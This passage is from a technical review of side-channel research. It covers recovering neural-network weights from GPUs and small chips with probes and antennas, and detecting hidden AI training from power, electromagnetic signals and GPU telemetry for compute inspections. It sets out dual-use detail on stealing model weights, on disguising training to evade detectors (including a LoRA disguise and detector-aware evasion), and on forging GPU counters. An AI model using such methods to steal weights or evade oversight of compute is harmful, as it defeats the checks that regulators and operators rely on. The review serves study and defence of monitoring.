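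The attack on the ARM chip needed about twice as many traces, which added less than a minute of recording. The largest network that Batina and colleagues show had three hidden layers of 6, 5 and 5 neurons. The 2019 version of their paper also covers convolutional networks. They also found that someone who already knows the weights can recover a secret input from one trace, provided the first layer multiplies that input by about 20 weights or more.

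### Weights from GPUs

GPUs are a much harder target because they do many multiplications at once and don't schedule them in a fixed order. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) was the first attack to recover weights from a GPU using a physical sensor. It was carried out on the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano, two NVIDIA boards for robots, cameras and similar devices.

BarraCUDA relies on the fact that a chip cannot add up a whole filter's products in one go. It keeps a running total:

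sⱼ = sⱼ₋₁ + wⱼ × xⱼ

where xⱼ is the j-th input, wⱼ the weight that multiplies it and sⱼ the total so far. If the attacker knows the previous total and the input, the only unknown is one weight. The attacker guesses it, calculates the new total and predicts how many bits will flip when the chip overwrites the old total with the new one. The correct guess should have the highest correlation with the signal.

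The attacker must first learn the order in which NVIDIA's software performs the additions and when each total appears in the trace. Horvath and colleagues worked out the order by examining the compiled code. To find the timing, they used a second board, identical to the victim's, on which they could set the weights. They recorded many runs with one weight held constant and many with that weight chosen at random. The chip was handling that weight at the moments when the two sets of traces differed statistically.

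The researchers removed the heatsinks, cooled the boards with a fan and placed the probe between capacitors in the power supply. The measurements required at least five billion samples a second. The victim network was EfficientNet-B0, a compact image network, with random rather than trained weights.

The researchers recovered 9,564 parameters from the first two layers on the Jetson Nano. This required up to 20 million traces, which took ten days to record and a day or two to align. On the Orin Nano, which stored weights as 8-bit integers, they recovered 316 weights from the first layer with at most 3 million traces. Running the network on 16 images at a time instead of one raised the number of traces needed only from about 300,000 to 500,000, because a small GPU still processes much of a large batch sequentially.

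Both attacks targeted the GPU's general-purpose cores. Newer software for large networks mostly uses Tensor Cores, separate units that multiply small matrices in one instruction. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) attacked these on an Orin Nano, using an infrared image of the bare chip to help find where to hold the probe. A GPU runs its threads in groups of 32, and in the instruction they studied, each weight multiplies 16 different inputs at once. BarraCUDA predicts the bit flips of a single thread and treats the rest as noise. Kraken adds up the flips of all 16 products, which turns much of that noise into signal. The same weight is also used again later in the run, and combining several of these moments improved the result further.

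With this method, Horvath and colleagues recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small image network. They report an average of 100,000 to 300,000 traces per weight, and in one example the correct value ranked first after about 10,000. BarraCUDA averaged only about 300,000 on the same model of board, so the improvement is smaller than they suggest when they say BarraCUDA needed millions. However, Kraken faced a faster clock and more parallel work.

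In the first layer, each result the instruction stored depended on four weights, so the attackers would have had to test 4.3 billion combinations. They avoided this by setting three of the four inputs to zero. The attack would be much harder for someone who cannot choose the inputs that precisely.

### A language model at one metre

In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues also pointed an antenna at an RTX 4090, a desktop GPU, while it ran Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights. The antenna was 25 centimetres away in some tests and a metre away, behind glass, in others. They tuned it to the chip's clock frequency because they expected the clock signal to carry more detail about the numbers being processed than the stronger memory signal that Liang and colleagues had used.

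The number of tokens the model produced was easy to read because each token's pass through the network was visible. Runs with larger batches took longer. Statistical comparisons also showed that the signal changed with the model's inputs and with a single weight in its first layer.

To test whether an attacker could recover a weight, the researchers assumed that seven of the eight weights in a calculation were already known. The eighth had 5,106 possible values. Using two million recordings made at one metre through glass, they ranked those values for one weight in each of three matrices. The true value ranked first in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. This is clear evidence that information about the weights reaches the antenna. But the attack fully identified only one of the three weights, even with the other seven in each calculation known, and the researchers say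 that exploiting the leak isn't yet practical.

### The cost of a full set of weights

These attacks recovered at most a few thousand weights at a time, while large language models have billions. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, a survey by Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2026), contrasts them with attacks on encryption, where the secret is a short key of fixed length. The strength of the leak can also vary from layer to layer.

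In BarraCUDA, Horvath and colleagues could reuse the same traces for every weight, but the analysis still took about six minutes per 16-bit weight. At that speed, one machine would need more than eleven years for a million weights and about 4.6 million years for the 405 billion weights of Llama 3.1 405B. Even 100,000 machines would need about 46 years for the Llama model. Horvath and colleagues concluded that recovering all of EfficientNet-B0, which has a few million weights, was beyond their own computing resources but within reach of a well-funded company or state.

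The estimate for Llama understates the attacker's difficulty, because it assumes that each weight is as easy to isolate as in a small image network. In Llama 3.2 1B, each result that the GPU stores combines eight weights. To isolate one, the attacker would have to hold the combined contribution of the other seven constant and guess it too, which raises the search to as many as 2⁴⁴ combinations, about 500 million times as many as BarraCUDA tested for each weight. Holding that contribution constant is also difficult, because a language model first turns each piece of text into a fixed list of numbers. A user can choose the text but cannot set individual numbers to zero. Horvath and colleagues mention laser attacks on the chip as a possible way around this but doubt they would be practical.

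Larger chips also have more processing units. BarraCUDA suggests that an attacker might need several probes to cover all the units on a data-centre GPU, which would increase the cost of the attack. A model too large for one GPU would require probes on every chip that holds part of it.

An attacker can aim for something easier than the full set of weights. Many companies adapt an open model with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes only a small part of the weights, and *Kraken* points out that a thief would need only that part. Adnan Siraj Rakin, a researcher at Binghamton University, argues on the blog Computer Architecture Today (2026) that an exact copy is the wrong goal. He thinks no existing side channel can reliably recover weights at the scale of language models. He suggests looking for coarser information, such as how many weights are zero or how many bits each one uses, and using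 it to help train a model that behaves like the original. But that requires suitable training data, which the attacker may not have.

### From attack to inspection

Recordings of 10,000 to 47,000 samples a second were enough to separate individual layers. An inspector would look for the phases of a training step, which last much longer than a layer, so a three-dollar sensor on each GPU's power cable should be fast enough to show them. The sensor would sample far more slowly than the probes that recovered weights, but it could still reveal a model's layout.

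But none of these experiments recorded training. Maia and colleagues suggest that an attacker who recorded training could filter out the backward pass and study the forward pass. An inspector checking for training would look for the backward pass. A classifier trained only on inference has no label for it and might well mistake it for a familiar layer.

Every victim network also ran on a single GPU, whereas a large model runs on many at once. Cable sensors may extend to many chips, since Maia and colleagues easily separated GPUs in one workstation as long as the power cables were more than seven millimetres apart. An antenna several metres away would pick up all the GPUs together. Xiao and colleagues propose using several antennas to separate the signals but have not tried it.

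Needing an identical chip to practise on would be less of a problem for an inspector than for an attacker. An agreement could require the operator to supply one, or let the inspector record declared work on the operator's own machines, as the signature check requires. Matching the hardware and software this way would avoid most of the losses that Maia's and Xiao's teams measured when they changed one or the other.

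No such arrangement would help against an operator who resists, and none of the victims in these experiments resisted. But Maia and colleagues tested some forms of interference and found that a second program using about half of the GPU's capacity pushed accuracy below 50%. An inspector with a recording of the declared work might notice the second program because the signal would no longer match. But if the operator was already running the second program when the inspector made the recording, the recorded signature would include it.

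## Monitoring of cooperative machines: supercomputers, clouds and embedded devices

Operators of large computers want to know what runs on them so that they can place jobs efficiently, plan the electricity supply and catch misuse, such as researchers mining cryptocurrency on a US National Science Foundation supercomputer in 2014. They can put sensors wherever they like. Their studies therefore cover working machines and, in one case, a year of jobs, far more than any attack experiment has covered, but nobody in these studies was trying to hide what they were running.

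### Recognising programs on a supercomputer

In *Catch Me If You Can*, Copos and Peisert (2020) put one current sensor on the power feed of a rack of 36 servers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. They ran each of 12 benchmarks (test programs that imitate scientific calculations) 50 times and recorded the current 120 times a second. They cut the recordings into two-second windows, described each window by measures such as its maximum and spread, and trained a classifier on groups of four windows.

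Two programs finished too quickly to test. The classifier identified three of the other ten perfectly and three more well. It did badly on programs whose power draw was nearly flat. It recognised one of them only 3% of the time, and when it named another, it was right only 17% of the time.

Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues, in *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures*, repeated the experiment on a single IBM server. They measured its power at the wall socket 200 times a second because the server's built-in readings were too coarse. With six benchmarks, each running alone for about five minutes, their classifier scored 98% on a measure that combines missed programs and wrong labels. The score fell to 85% when the same benchmarks ran with varying numbers of parallel processes. Accuracy improved when each number of processes had its own label, so an inspector might need a separate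 signature for each way of splitting up a job.

A rack normally runs several jobs at once. To imitate this, Copos and Peisert added the power recordings of up to ten other programs to the recording of the one they were looking for. They argue that this is equivalent to running the programs together, because the scheduler gives each server to one job and the power of separate servers adds up. That is reasonable for a rack, but Köhler and colleagues point out that programs sharing one machine interfere with each other, so their combined draw may not equal the sum. Copos and Peisert's accuracy fell as they added more programs, and wrong labels increased faster than misses. One power-hungry program was still recognisable about 93% of the time with ten others added. A large training run among lighter jobs might stand out in the same way, but a small hidden job would be harder to detect beneath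 a large declared one.

In *Phase Recognition from Power Traces of HPC Workloads*, Granados, Probst and colleagues split each recording into phases and matched the phases one by one, because a signature of a whole recording cannot recognise a new combination of known programs. They used 388 recordings of 21 benchmarks. An inspector would need something similar to detect an operator who alternates permitted and forbidden work.

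### A year of jobs on Summit

Karimi, Sattar and colleagues (2024), in *Profiling and Modeling of Power Characteristics of Leadership-Scale HPC System Workloads*, used telemetry from all of 2021 on Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Summit recorded each server's power once a second, producing 268 billion rows of data. For each job, they averaged the power over ten-second intervals and across all the job's servers. They described the resulting curve with 186 numbers, most of them counts of rises and falls of different sizes, and used a neural network to compress these to ten.

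Nobody had labelled the jobs by program, so a clustering algorithm grouped those with similar curves into 119 classes. Karimi and colleagues then trained a classifier to assign further jobs to these classes. It was right 93% of the time with 17 classes and 86% with all 119.

Each class is a shape of power curve, and the classifier learned to reproduce a grouping that another algorithm had made from the same readings, so these figures don't show that power identifies programs. Only 60,000 of about 200,000 jobs ended up in the 119 classes. The rest resembled too few other jobs or fell into clusters of mixed shapes. Most machine-learning jobs were in the same broad category as aerodynamics, heavy computation at high power. Averaging over ten seconds would also erase the roughly one-second rhythm of a training run. *Minos* (2026) describes a grouping method that keeps more of the fast detail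 by counting how often and how far a GPU's power spikes above its rated limit.

Karimi and colleagues also tested how long their classes stayed useful, a question that Scher and Thiergart left open for signatures. A classifier trained on one month of jobs was right 76% of the time in the following week and 66% over the following three months. One trained on nine months of jobs was right 87% and 49% of the time over the same periods. The researchers therefore propose repeating the clustering every three or four months, with a person approving each new class. Summit's users bring new programs all the time, so a cluster that serves one language model might keep its signature longer. Still, an inspector who relied on signatures recorded a year earlier would be taking a risk.

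A signature check also has to detect work that matches nothing on record. Karimi and colleagues tested this with a classifier that labelled a job unknown if it lay beyond a set distance from the centre of the nearest known class. It recognised unknown jobs 82% to 91% of the time, and did almost as well three months ahead as one week ahead. These results are more encouraging than those for known classes, but the unknown jobs in the test came from other well-defined classes, not from the 140,000 jobs that fitted no class.

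### Where the labels come from

*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) had more reliable labels because the researchers ran the jobs themselves. They trained networks of 26 architectures in 3,430 jobs on a cluster with 448 NVIDIA V100 GPUs. For one minute of each job, they sampled seven readings from the GPUs about nine times a second: how busy the chip and its memory were, how much memory was used and free, two temperatures, and power.

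The best classifier identified the correct architecture 93% of the time using one minute of data from the middle of a job. With data from the first minute, the best score was 83%, and Tang and colleagues suggest that jobs look alike while they load their data. The classifier that reached 93% ignored the order of events and used only how much each reading varied and how each pair of readings varied together. This favours telemetry over a single power sensor, which has no second reading to compare. But the operator's software supplies all seven readings. Every labelled job was a training run, so the result doesn't show whether the method can distinguish training from inference.

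An inspector would rarely be able to run the operator's jobs and would therefore have to take the labels from the operator's declaration. Scher and Thiergart propose temporary access to code, which would let the inspector check these labels.

### The power profile of AI servers

Cloud companies have closely measured the power use of AI servers because electricity limits how many they can install. *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud* (Patel, Choukse and colleagues, 2024) reports such measurements made at Microsoft Azure and uses them to design POLCA, a system for fitting more servers into inference clusters without exceeding their power supply.

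They first fine-tuned three language models on a server with eight NVIDIA A100 GPUs and measured the power every tenth of a second. A step of the smallest model, RoBERTa, took about a second. Power dipped slightly between the forward and backward passes and more deeply at the end of the step, when the GPUs waited for one another. In this second dip, power fell to 75% of the GPUs' rated limit for RoBERTa, 50% for GPT-NeoX and 20%, the level of an idle chip, for Flan-T5. A detector that looks for a deep dip could therefore miss a model like RoBERTa.

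Inference servers drew as much power at their peak as training servers, because processing a prompt often pushed the GPUs past their rated limit. Patel and colleagues found a difference between training and inference when they measured the total power of whole rows of racks in production clusters every two seconds.

| Power as a share of the cluster's supply | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
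| Highest use | 97% | 79% |
| Largest rise within two seconds | 37.5% | 9% |
| Pattern | Coordinated swings every few seconds | Daily cycle with small variations |

Power swings from training add up across servers because the GPUs are synchronised, whereas inference requests arrive at different times, so spikes on one server offset dips on another. A meter covering many machines therefore shows a difference between training and inference that a meter on one server may not. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review, describes similar swings at training sites, where power can drop within seconds from near full to the 20–25% that idle equipment draws, and recover as fast.

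These measurements are the strongest support for an inspector's meter because they come from working commercial clusters. But they describe ordinary behaviour, and the inference cluster ran an interactive service, where demand falls at night. A cluster processing a queue of stored documents would have no daily cycle and could run close to full power all the time. Training can also look different for innocent reasons. When Patel and colleagues held the GPUs at a lower clock speed, peak power fell by 22% for two of the models while training slowed by only 10%. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* warns that power swings at certain frequencies can damage the grid, which gives operators another reason to flatten them.

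Average power cannot replace power fluctuations as a way to identify a workload. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports readings taken once a minute from a server with eight H100s. The server's median draw was 7.92 kilowatts while it trained a language model with 13 billion weights, and 7.97 kilowatts during a stress test that only multiplies matrices to heat the chips. Training the same image network drew 4.68 kilowatts with batches of 512 images and 6.26 kilowatts, a third more, with batches of 4,096. The run with larger batches finished in about five hours instead of almost 27 and used a quarter of the energy. An inspector could not tell from a monthly electricity bill which of these jobs had run or how much training had been done.

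Recordings from a whole facility are scarcer. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) reports the power use of H100s during training, fine-tuning and inference, measured ten times a second, and its data are public. Its whole-facility profiles, however, were simulated by scheduling many copies of these recordings. Such a simulation can be only as irregular as the jobs and arrival times put into it. Kimpson and colleagues also had no facility data and generated their traces from a model built to study grid stability.

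### One sensor for ten servers

Most data centres meter groups of machines, since a meter on every server is expensive. In a colocation centre, where customers bring their own servers to a shared building, the landlord may not be allowed to open a customer's rack. *Enabling Low-Cost Server Level Power Monitoring in Data Centers Using Conducted EMI* (Sen Gupta, Talukder and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to measure each server's power from outside, using the electrical noise that its power supply sends back into the wiring.

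A power supply has to draw current in a smooth wave that follows the mains voltage. It does this by switching a transistor on and off tens of thousands of times a second, which leaves a small ripple on the current. Sen Gupta and colleagues describe the current as

i(t) = a₁ cos(2πf₀t) + a₂ cos(2πf₀t) cos(2πf_p t)

The first term delivers the power at the grid frequency f₀, which is 60 hertz in the United States. The second is the ripple, at the much higher switching frequency f_p. Its strength a₂ is far smaller than a₁ but changes with the power the server draws. Small differences between components give each supply its own f_p, even within one production batch, so the ripples from many servers appear at different frequencies. One voltage sensor can pick them all up, and software converts the strength of each ripple to watts.

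In a five-day test with ten Dell and Lenovo servers, the average error was below about 7%. The method needs a separate sensor for each section of wiring, because transformers block the ripple. It doesn't work where servers run on direct current or share a power supply, so it would also fail on an AI rack with shared supplies.

The output is each server's power draw in watts, which doesn't show what the server is computing. Even so, Sen Gupta and colleagues suggest using their sensor to detect false readings from existing meters. An inspector could compare its output with the operator's telemetry without any classifier. If the telemetry listed a server as idle while its ripple showed full load, the discrepancy would need explaining.

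### Catching intruders on small devices

Embedded devices, such as medical pumps and factory controllers, often cannot run antivirus software, so researchers have looked for malware by monitoring the devices from outside. WattsUpDoc, which Clark, Ransford and colleagues published in 2013, monitored the power draw of a machine that mixes drugs for hospitals and of a computer used in electrical substations. It detected known malware with at least 94% accuracy and malware it had not trained on with at least 85%. From 2015 the US defence research agency DARPA funded similar work in its programme Leveraging the Analog Domain for Security, which aimed to monitor connected devices through their electromagnetic, acoustic and power emissions.

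MagTracer, a system from 2023, applied the idea to GPUs. It uses the magnetic field that leaks from the card to look for cryptocurrency mining by hijackers. Mining suits detection because it repeats one specialised calculation for hours, and a miner who slows down or disguises the calculation earns less. Someone hiding a training run might accept such a loss, and the tests of disguised training on a GPU have to be based on that assumption.

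In these cases the owner wants the intruder found and will help to record a clean machine, whereas in an inspection the owner is the suspect. EMMA, a 2019 system for embedded devices, comes closer to an inspection because it does not require the device to be trusted. The inspecting party sends a random challenge, and the device must answer with a checksum, a short number calculated from the challenge and its own program. Older methods only timed the answer, so a compromised device could pass if it did the extra work of cheating quickly enough. EMMA also records the device's electromagnetic signal during the calculation, to confirm that it ran the genuine checksum code.

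The inspecting party chooses the computation, so it knows in advance what signal to expect and needs no library of everything the device might run. Tests of EMMA used an Arduino Uno, a hobbyist board that executes one instruction at a time. A GPU's signal would be much harder to match to an exact sequence of code.

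## Laboratory tests of telling training from inference

Two studies in 2026 went beyond the work on cooperative machines. Both used the classifier approach to tell whether a job was training a network or running one, and both tested their detectors on training disguised to evade them.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used the chip's own telemetry in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, while Gargiulo and Kulp used their coil on the supply wires of an H200.

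### Nine counters, once a second

Rahman and Tajdari read nine counters once a second: how busy the GPU and its memory were, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent to and received from the rest of the computer. All NVIDIA GPUs from the past decade report these without slowing down. More detailed counters exist, but reading them requires a profiler that makes a job run 13 to 54 times longer.

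The researchers ran 1,404 jobs on nine types of NVIDIA GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre model. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and physics simulations. The training jobs ranged from small image networks to language models with 70 billion weights spread over several GPUs. The researchers disguised 421 of the training jobs.

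Training is mostly compute-bound, so the chip does many operations per byte it fetches, but other jobs can have a similar ratio. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 jobs other than training on an H100, and 101 of them fell within the range that training occupies. Prefill on some language models matched training almost exactly. They concluded that a detector has to look at how the readings change over time.

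They therefore cut the recordings into 30-second windows and described each window with 166 numbers, called features. Most are ordinary statistics, such as the average, spread and extremes of each counter. Fifteen measure how closely a counter's readings match its readings 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 seconds earlier, which helps reveal slow, repeating patterns. Others combine counters, for example by dividing power by how busy the chip is, or track how quickly memory use levels off.

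Readings this slow can't show the dip at the end of each training step. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's software also smooths the power figure by reporting an average over one second. Slower events are still visible. In Wang and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, power dropped to a low plateau each time the run paused to save a copy of the model.

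The detector is a random forest, a collection of several hundred decision trees that vote. Each tree learns from a random part of the examples, so the trees tend to make different mistakes. The version that Rahman and Tajdari propose for real use has two forests. The first uses every feature to decide whether a job is AI work. The second decides between training and inference. They left the absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed out of the second forest because it might otherwise have learned to recognize a particular GPU or model instead of training.

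The detector was right 98.2% of the time on runs it had not seen. It flagged 98.9% of training and gave false alarms on 3.06% of everything else. Five-second windows, with only five readings of each counter, worked almost as well. These figures cover nearly all the runs, including the disguised ones, but the detector had learned from other runs that used the same disguises.

### One current, ten million times a second

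Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion weights. Each model ran in four modes: inference, full fine-tuning, LoRA, and fine-tuning with gradient accumulation, in which the chip adds up the gradients from several small batches before each update. Ten five-second recordings of each model in each mode gave 680 traces. Another 250 traces came from 25 kinds of non-AI activity, including sorting, copying memory and sitting idle, for a total of 930.

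They described each trace with 30 features, none of which depends on the signal's overall strength. Twenty-two describe how the trace's power is divided among frequencies from 20 hertz to 8 megahertz. The other eight describe its outline over time, such as how often it repeats and how much of the window is quiet. Two random forests then made the same two decisions as in the telemetry study.

The detector was 97% accurate on models it had not been trained on. Always answering "training" would have been right for 55% of the traces. The detector's average score across the three classes, which counts each class equally and penalises both misses and wrong labels, was 0.955 out of 1.

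The inference recordings contained only forward passes over a prompt, in batches of the same size as in training. This made the test harder in one way, because training includes the same forward pass and the detector had to recognise what comes after it. But Gargiulo and Kulp did not record decode, the phase where a chatbot's chips spend much of their time, so their accuracy figure doesn't cover that half of ordinary inference.

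### Why the update stands out

The optimizer update stands out in these traces because, while the chip waits for memory, the current is quieter than in the forward or backward pass. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the phases differ most below 200 hertz.

Less than 1.5% of the signal's power lies above 20 kilohertz, in every phase of training and in inference. Kimpson's own recordings were similar, with 99.3% of the variation during training below that frequency. The chip's clock ticks more than a billion times a second, but the voltage regulators and capacitors on the card probably smooth out fast changes before they reach the supply cable. The remaining signal follows the program, which changes much more slowly. One training step on these models takes roughly a second, while a 20-kilohertz signal repeats every 50 microseconds.

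A recording can only capture frequencies up to half its sampling rate, so 38,000 samples a second cover those up to 19 kilohertz. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced their recordings to that rate, accuracy fell only from 96.6% to 94.6%, so an inspector could use much cheaper recording equipment.

### Other chips and other models

A detector used for inspections has to work on chips and models its makers never recorded. Rahman and Tajdari tested this for chips by training the detector without one of the nine GPU types and then running it on that type. On undisguised work, accuracy stayed above 99% for every type. But the data consisted of 1,404 runs of about 150 different jobs, so the training data probably included most of the same jobs on other GPUs, and the test seldom combined a new chip with a new job.

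Variety in the training data strongly affected accuracy. A detector trained on one type of data-centre GPU was more than 90% accurate on the others, but one trained on a gaming or laptop GPU often fell below 50% on data-centre chips. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that a regulator could train a single classifier on a range of GPUs and use it on any GPU, even types the regulator has never sampled. Their evidence supports this for NVIDIA chips from the same few generations, but they didn't test chips from AMD, Huawei, Google or Amazon, or any job spread over more than eight GPUs.

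When they held out one kind of undisguised workload instead of one GPU type, accuracy averaged 97.6%. This is the best figure to compare with the 97% that Gargiulo and Kulp reached on unseen models, and the similarity of the two figures suggests that undisguised training is about equally easy to detect from either kind of reading.

All of the probe study's recordings came from one H200, so it has no results for other chips. Gargiulo and Kulp take some encouragement from the telemetry study, but the comparison is loose because telemetry reports the same quantities on every NVIDIA chip, whereas the spectrum of a supply current depends on the card's circuitry. Maia and colleagues' cable sensor lost accuracy on unfamiliar GPU models, so the probe would probably lose some too.

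The researchers in the probe study also chose their training jobs so that every training trace held at least one complete update, and for three models they shortened the accumulation cycle to ensure this. Scher and Thiergart estimated 6.2 seconds per batch for Llama 3.1 405B. At that rate, some five-second windows would contain no update even if nobody tried to disguise the run. Longer windows would solve this, but nobody has yet measured how well the detector works with them.

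### Disguised training

In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari designed new ways to make training look like something else, tested them against the current detector, and retrained the detector on the results. This produced 20 families of disguise. The first detector, trained only on undisguised workloads, caught anywhere from none to all of the disguised runs, depending on the family. After the detector was retrained on a disguise, it caught that disguise every time.

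A real operator would probably try something the inspector hadn't seen. To imitate this, the researchers trained the detector on all the families but one and tested it on the one left out. It caught an average of 95.2% across the disguises that an outsider could design without seeing the detector. (Gargiulo and Kulp quote this average as 98.2%, which is the accuracy on the whole corpus.) Results varied widely, and the detector caught only 59% of one disguise from the first round. It did best on training spread over several GPUs, where it caught at least 99.6% of every family. The researchers attribute this to the traffic between GPUs, but none of their nine counters measures the direct links that carry most of it, so the detector must be picking up the traffic's effect on other readings.

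The last round gave the evader full knowledge of the detector. Two families of the resulting runs evaded the existing detector up to 94% of the time. After retraining on other disguises, the detector caught 87% of one family and 43% of the other, which was a form of LoRA. Rahman and Tajdari treat full knowledge as a disaster scenario, in which a developer has stolen the regulator's classifier. Between states it might be normal, because a government is unlikely to accept accusations based on a detector it isn't allowed to examine, and once both sides have examined a detector, both know how to test against it.

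Gargiulo and Kulp tried four ways of disguising training on all 17 models, which produced another 680 traces. The table gives the share of disguised training that their detector caught, as a range across models. The extra rule in the last column checks for the update directly.

| What the detector had learned from | Three of the disguises | The LoRA disguise | LoRA disguise, with the extra rule |
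|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised work only | 74–100% | 30–74% | 90–100% |
| Undisguised work and the other three disguises | 99–100% | 48–88% | 98–100% |
| All four disguises, on other models | 100% | 86–100% | 100% |

The detector performed worse on unfamiliar disguises than on unfamiliar models, so a regulator would gain more from collecting disguises than from recording every new model.

The forest judges each trace by features calculated over the full five seconds, so a brief event may barely change them. The extra rule measures the deepest dip in the signal instead:

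depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average) / (median)

A steady signal gives a depth near 0. If the lowest average is a third of the median, the depth is about 0.67, close to what Gargiulo and Kulp typically measured in the LoRA disguise. An idle chip also produces dips, so the rule requires more than half of the signal's power during the dip to lie below 10 kilohertz. Updates pass this test, but idle periods fail it because their signal is mostly high-frequency noise.

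Gargiulo and Kulp set the rule's threshold using only undisguised recordings, but they designed the rule after seeing which disguise got through, so the 98% is not quite a result on an unseen strategy. They also chose the threshold so that it would cause no new false alarms on those recordings. When they set it on one part of the recordings and checked it on the rest, the false alarm rate rose by about 0.6 percentage points for the detector trained only on undisguised work and 2.5 for the one also trained on the other three disguises.

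The 48–88% and the 43% come from tests against evaders of unequal strength, so they don't show that the probe is harder to fool. Those who got the telemetry detector down to 43% had studied its inner workings, whereas Gargiulo and Kulp describe their own strategies as a limited set and did not tune them against their detector. It is still unknown how the probe would do against an evader who knew it well, including its extra rule.

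On four models, the disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69% compared with ordinary full fine-tuning, so the same training would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. The LoRA disguise, which was the hardest to detect, cut speed by 34% to 69%. LoRA normally runs much faster than full fine-tuning, so someone who would have used it anyway loses more speed than this. LoRA also restricts which weights can change, which limits what the model can learn.

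Rahman and Tajdari argue that such costs would be prohibitive for the largest training runs. That may be true for a company racing its competitors, but it is less certain for a state, which Scher and Thiergart argued might accept doubled costs. A state would find tripled costs harder to accept, and could also have three times as many chips to hide or explain.

Rahman and Tajdari also make a more general argument in the inspector's favor. Because of the backward pass, training on a piece of text uses around three times as much energy as running the model on it, and an evader can move that energy around but cannot remove it. This holds for a fixed amount of text, but an inspector who has only a declaration that the chip does inference doesn't know how much text it processed. Three times the energy could just as well come from serving three times as many users.

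### When training is rare

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if what it looks for is rare. In the telemetry study, 97.4% of the runs the detector labeled as training were labeled correctly, but most runs in that study were training. Hidden training might be far rarer in a cluster that actually serves users.

Suppose that one window in 1,000 is training, and that the detector performs as well as in the laboratory. Among a million windows, 1,000 contain training, and the detector flags 98.9% of them, or 989. It also flags 3.06% of the other 999,000, which is about 30,570. Of some 31,560 flags, 989 are right, or about 3%. In general, if p is the share of windows that are training, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

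d·p / (d·p + f·(1 − p))

When p is small, the false-alarm rate f matters much more than the detection rate d. Catching every training window instead of 98.9% would raise the share of flags that are right by less than a tenth of a percentage point. To make half of the flags right, f would have to fall about thirtyfold, to 0.1%. The rule for the LoRA disguise raises f by 2.5 points, which at the same p would add 25 false flags for every window of actual training.

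If the detector classified one window every 30 seconds, a GPU running only inference would set off about 88 false alarms a day, and an inspector might have to ask to see confidential code for each one. Rahman and Tajdari note that users can adjust the detector's threshold, and they expect a regulator looking for secret training to lower it to miss less. If training is rare, that regulator would soon have more flags than it could investigate.

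Requiring several flags in a row helps if the errors are independent. Three consecutive false flags would occur in about 3 of every 100,000 cases. The detector would still catch 97% of training, and about 97% of alarms would be right. But errors are unlikely to be independent. A permitted job that resembles training will probably resemble it in every window, as prefill did when Kimpson refitted one version of Gargiulo and Kulp's detector and tried it on new recordings. Flags from one unusual but permitted job could then fill the inspector's list for weeks, until someone investigated the job and added it to the detector's training data.

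### Readings that the operator controls

The telemetry results all assume that the readings are true, as Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge. They distinguish two users of their detector. A cloud company monitoring its customers could use it now, because the company owns the machines and the customers can't alter the counters. For an inspector monitoring the owner, they list three things the hardware would have to provide: a way to read the counters that the owner can't tamper with, a signed channel to carry the readings, and proof that nobody has replaced the monitoring software.

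*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports that someone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the counters on current GPUs, and that even the H100 has no sealed log of its own activity. Rahman has since moved towards outside sensors. In a request for research funding on Manifund, *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, he concedes that an evader could feed false readings to his detector. He proposes to measure a set of GPUs with a thermal camera, microphones, magnetic sensors ($5 each) and a Rogowski coil ($150).

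Power readings can be wrong even when nobody has tampered with them. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) tested more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs and found that the power sensors on the A100 and H100 measure only a quarter of the running time. Reading the sensors more often in software wouldn't recover the missing detail. NVIDIA's documentation gives an error of about 5%, according to *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*.

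An outside meter can still check some of what the telemetry reports. On a desktop computer with an RTX 5080, Rahman and Tajdari compared the GPU's power readings with those of a household smart plug over 49 jobs. For honest work, the plug showed

wall power ≈ 0.97 × reported GPU power + 76 watts

so the two rose together almost watt for watt, with a typical error of 38 watts. A forged power reading would have to match the meter to within that margin. The plug also exposed something that the GPU's counters had missed. During some of the disguised runs, the gap between wall power and reported GPU power was 180 to 230 watts, instead of the usual 68 to 80, because the rest of the computer was working harder. But a plug can check only one of the nine counters, and on a server with eight GPUs and many other parts the comparison would be much rougher.

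The probe does not rely on the operator's software, but the inspector must fit a coil to each monitored GPU and then stop the operator from interfering with it. Gargiulo and Kulp think this would probably require a continuous presence on site. The coil in these experiments measured only the card's separate power cable. Kimpson, who used a similar set-up, points out that this misses the current the GPU draws through its slot in the computer.

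Telemetry is easier to collect than probe readings. The counters contain no weights, data or code, so Rahman and Tajdari describe telemetry as protecting the operator's privacy, but Tang's and Chaudhuri's teams identified networks from similar readings. A probe doesn't necessarily protect privacy better, since cable sensors can also reveal a network's layout.

### Timed puzzles

An inspector who trusts neither the computer nor the GPU could give the GPU a task and time its response. A chip busy with other work should respond late. EMMA did this with small devices, and Monfared and colleagues adapted the idea to GPUs.

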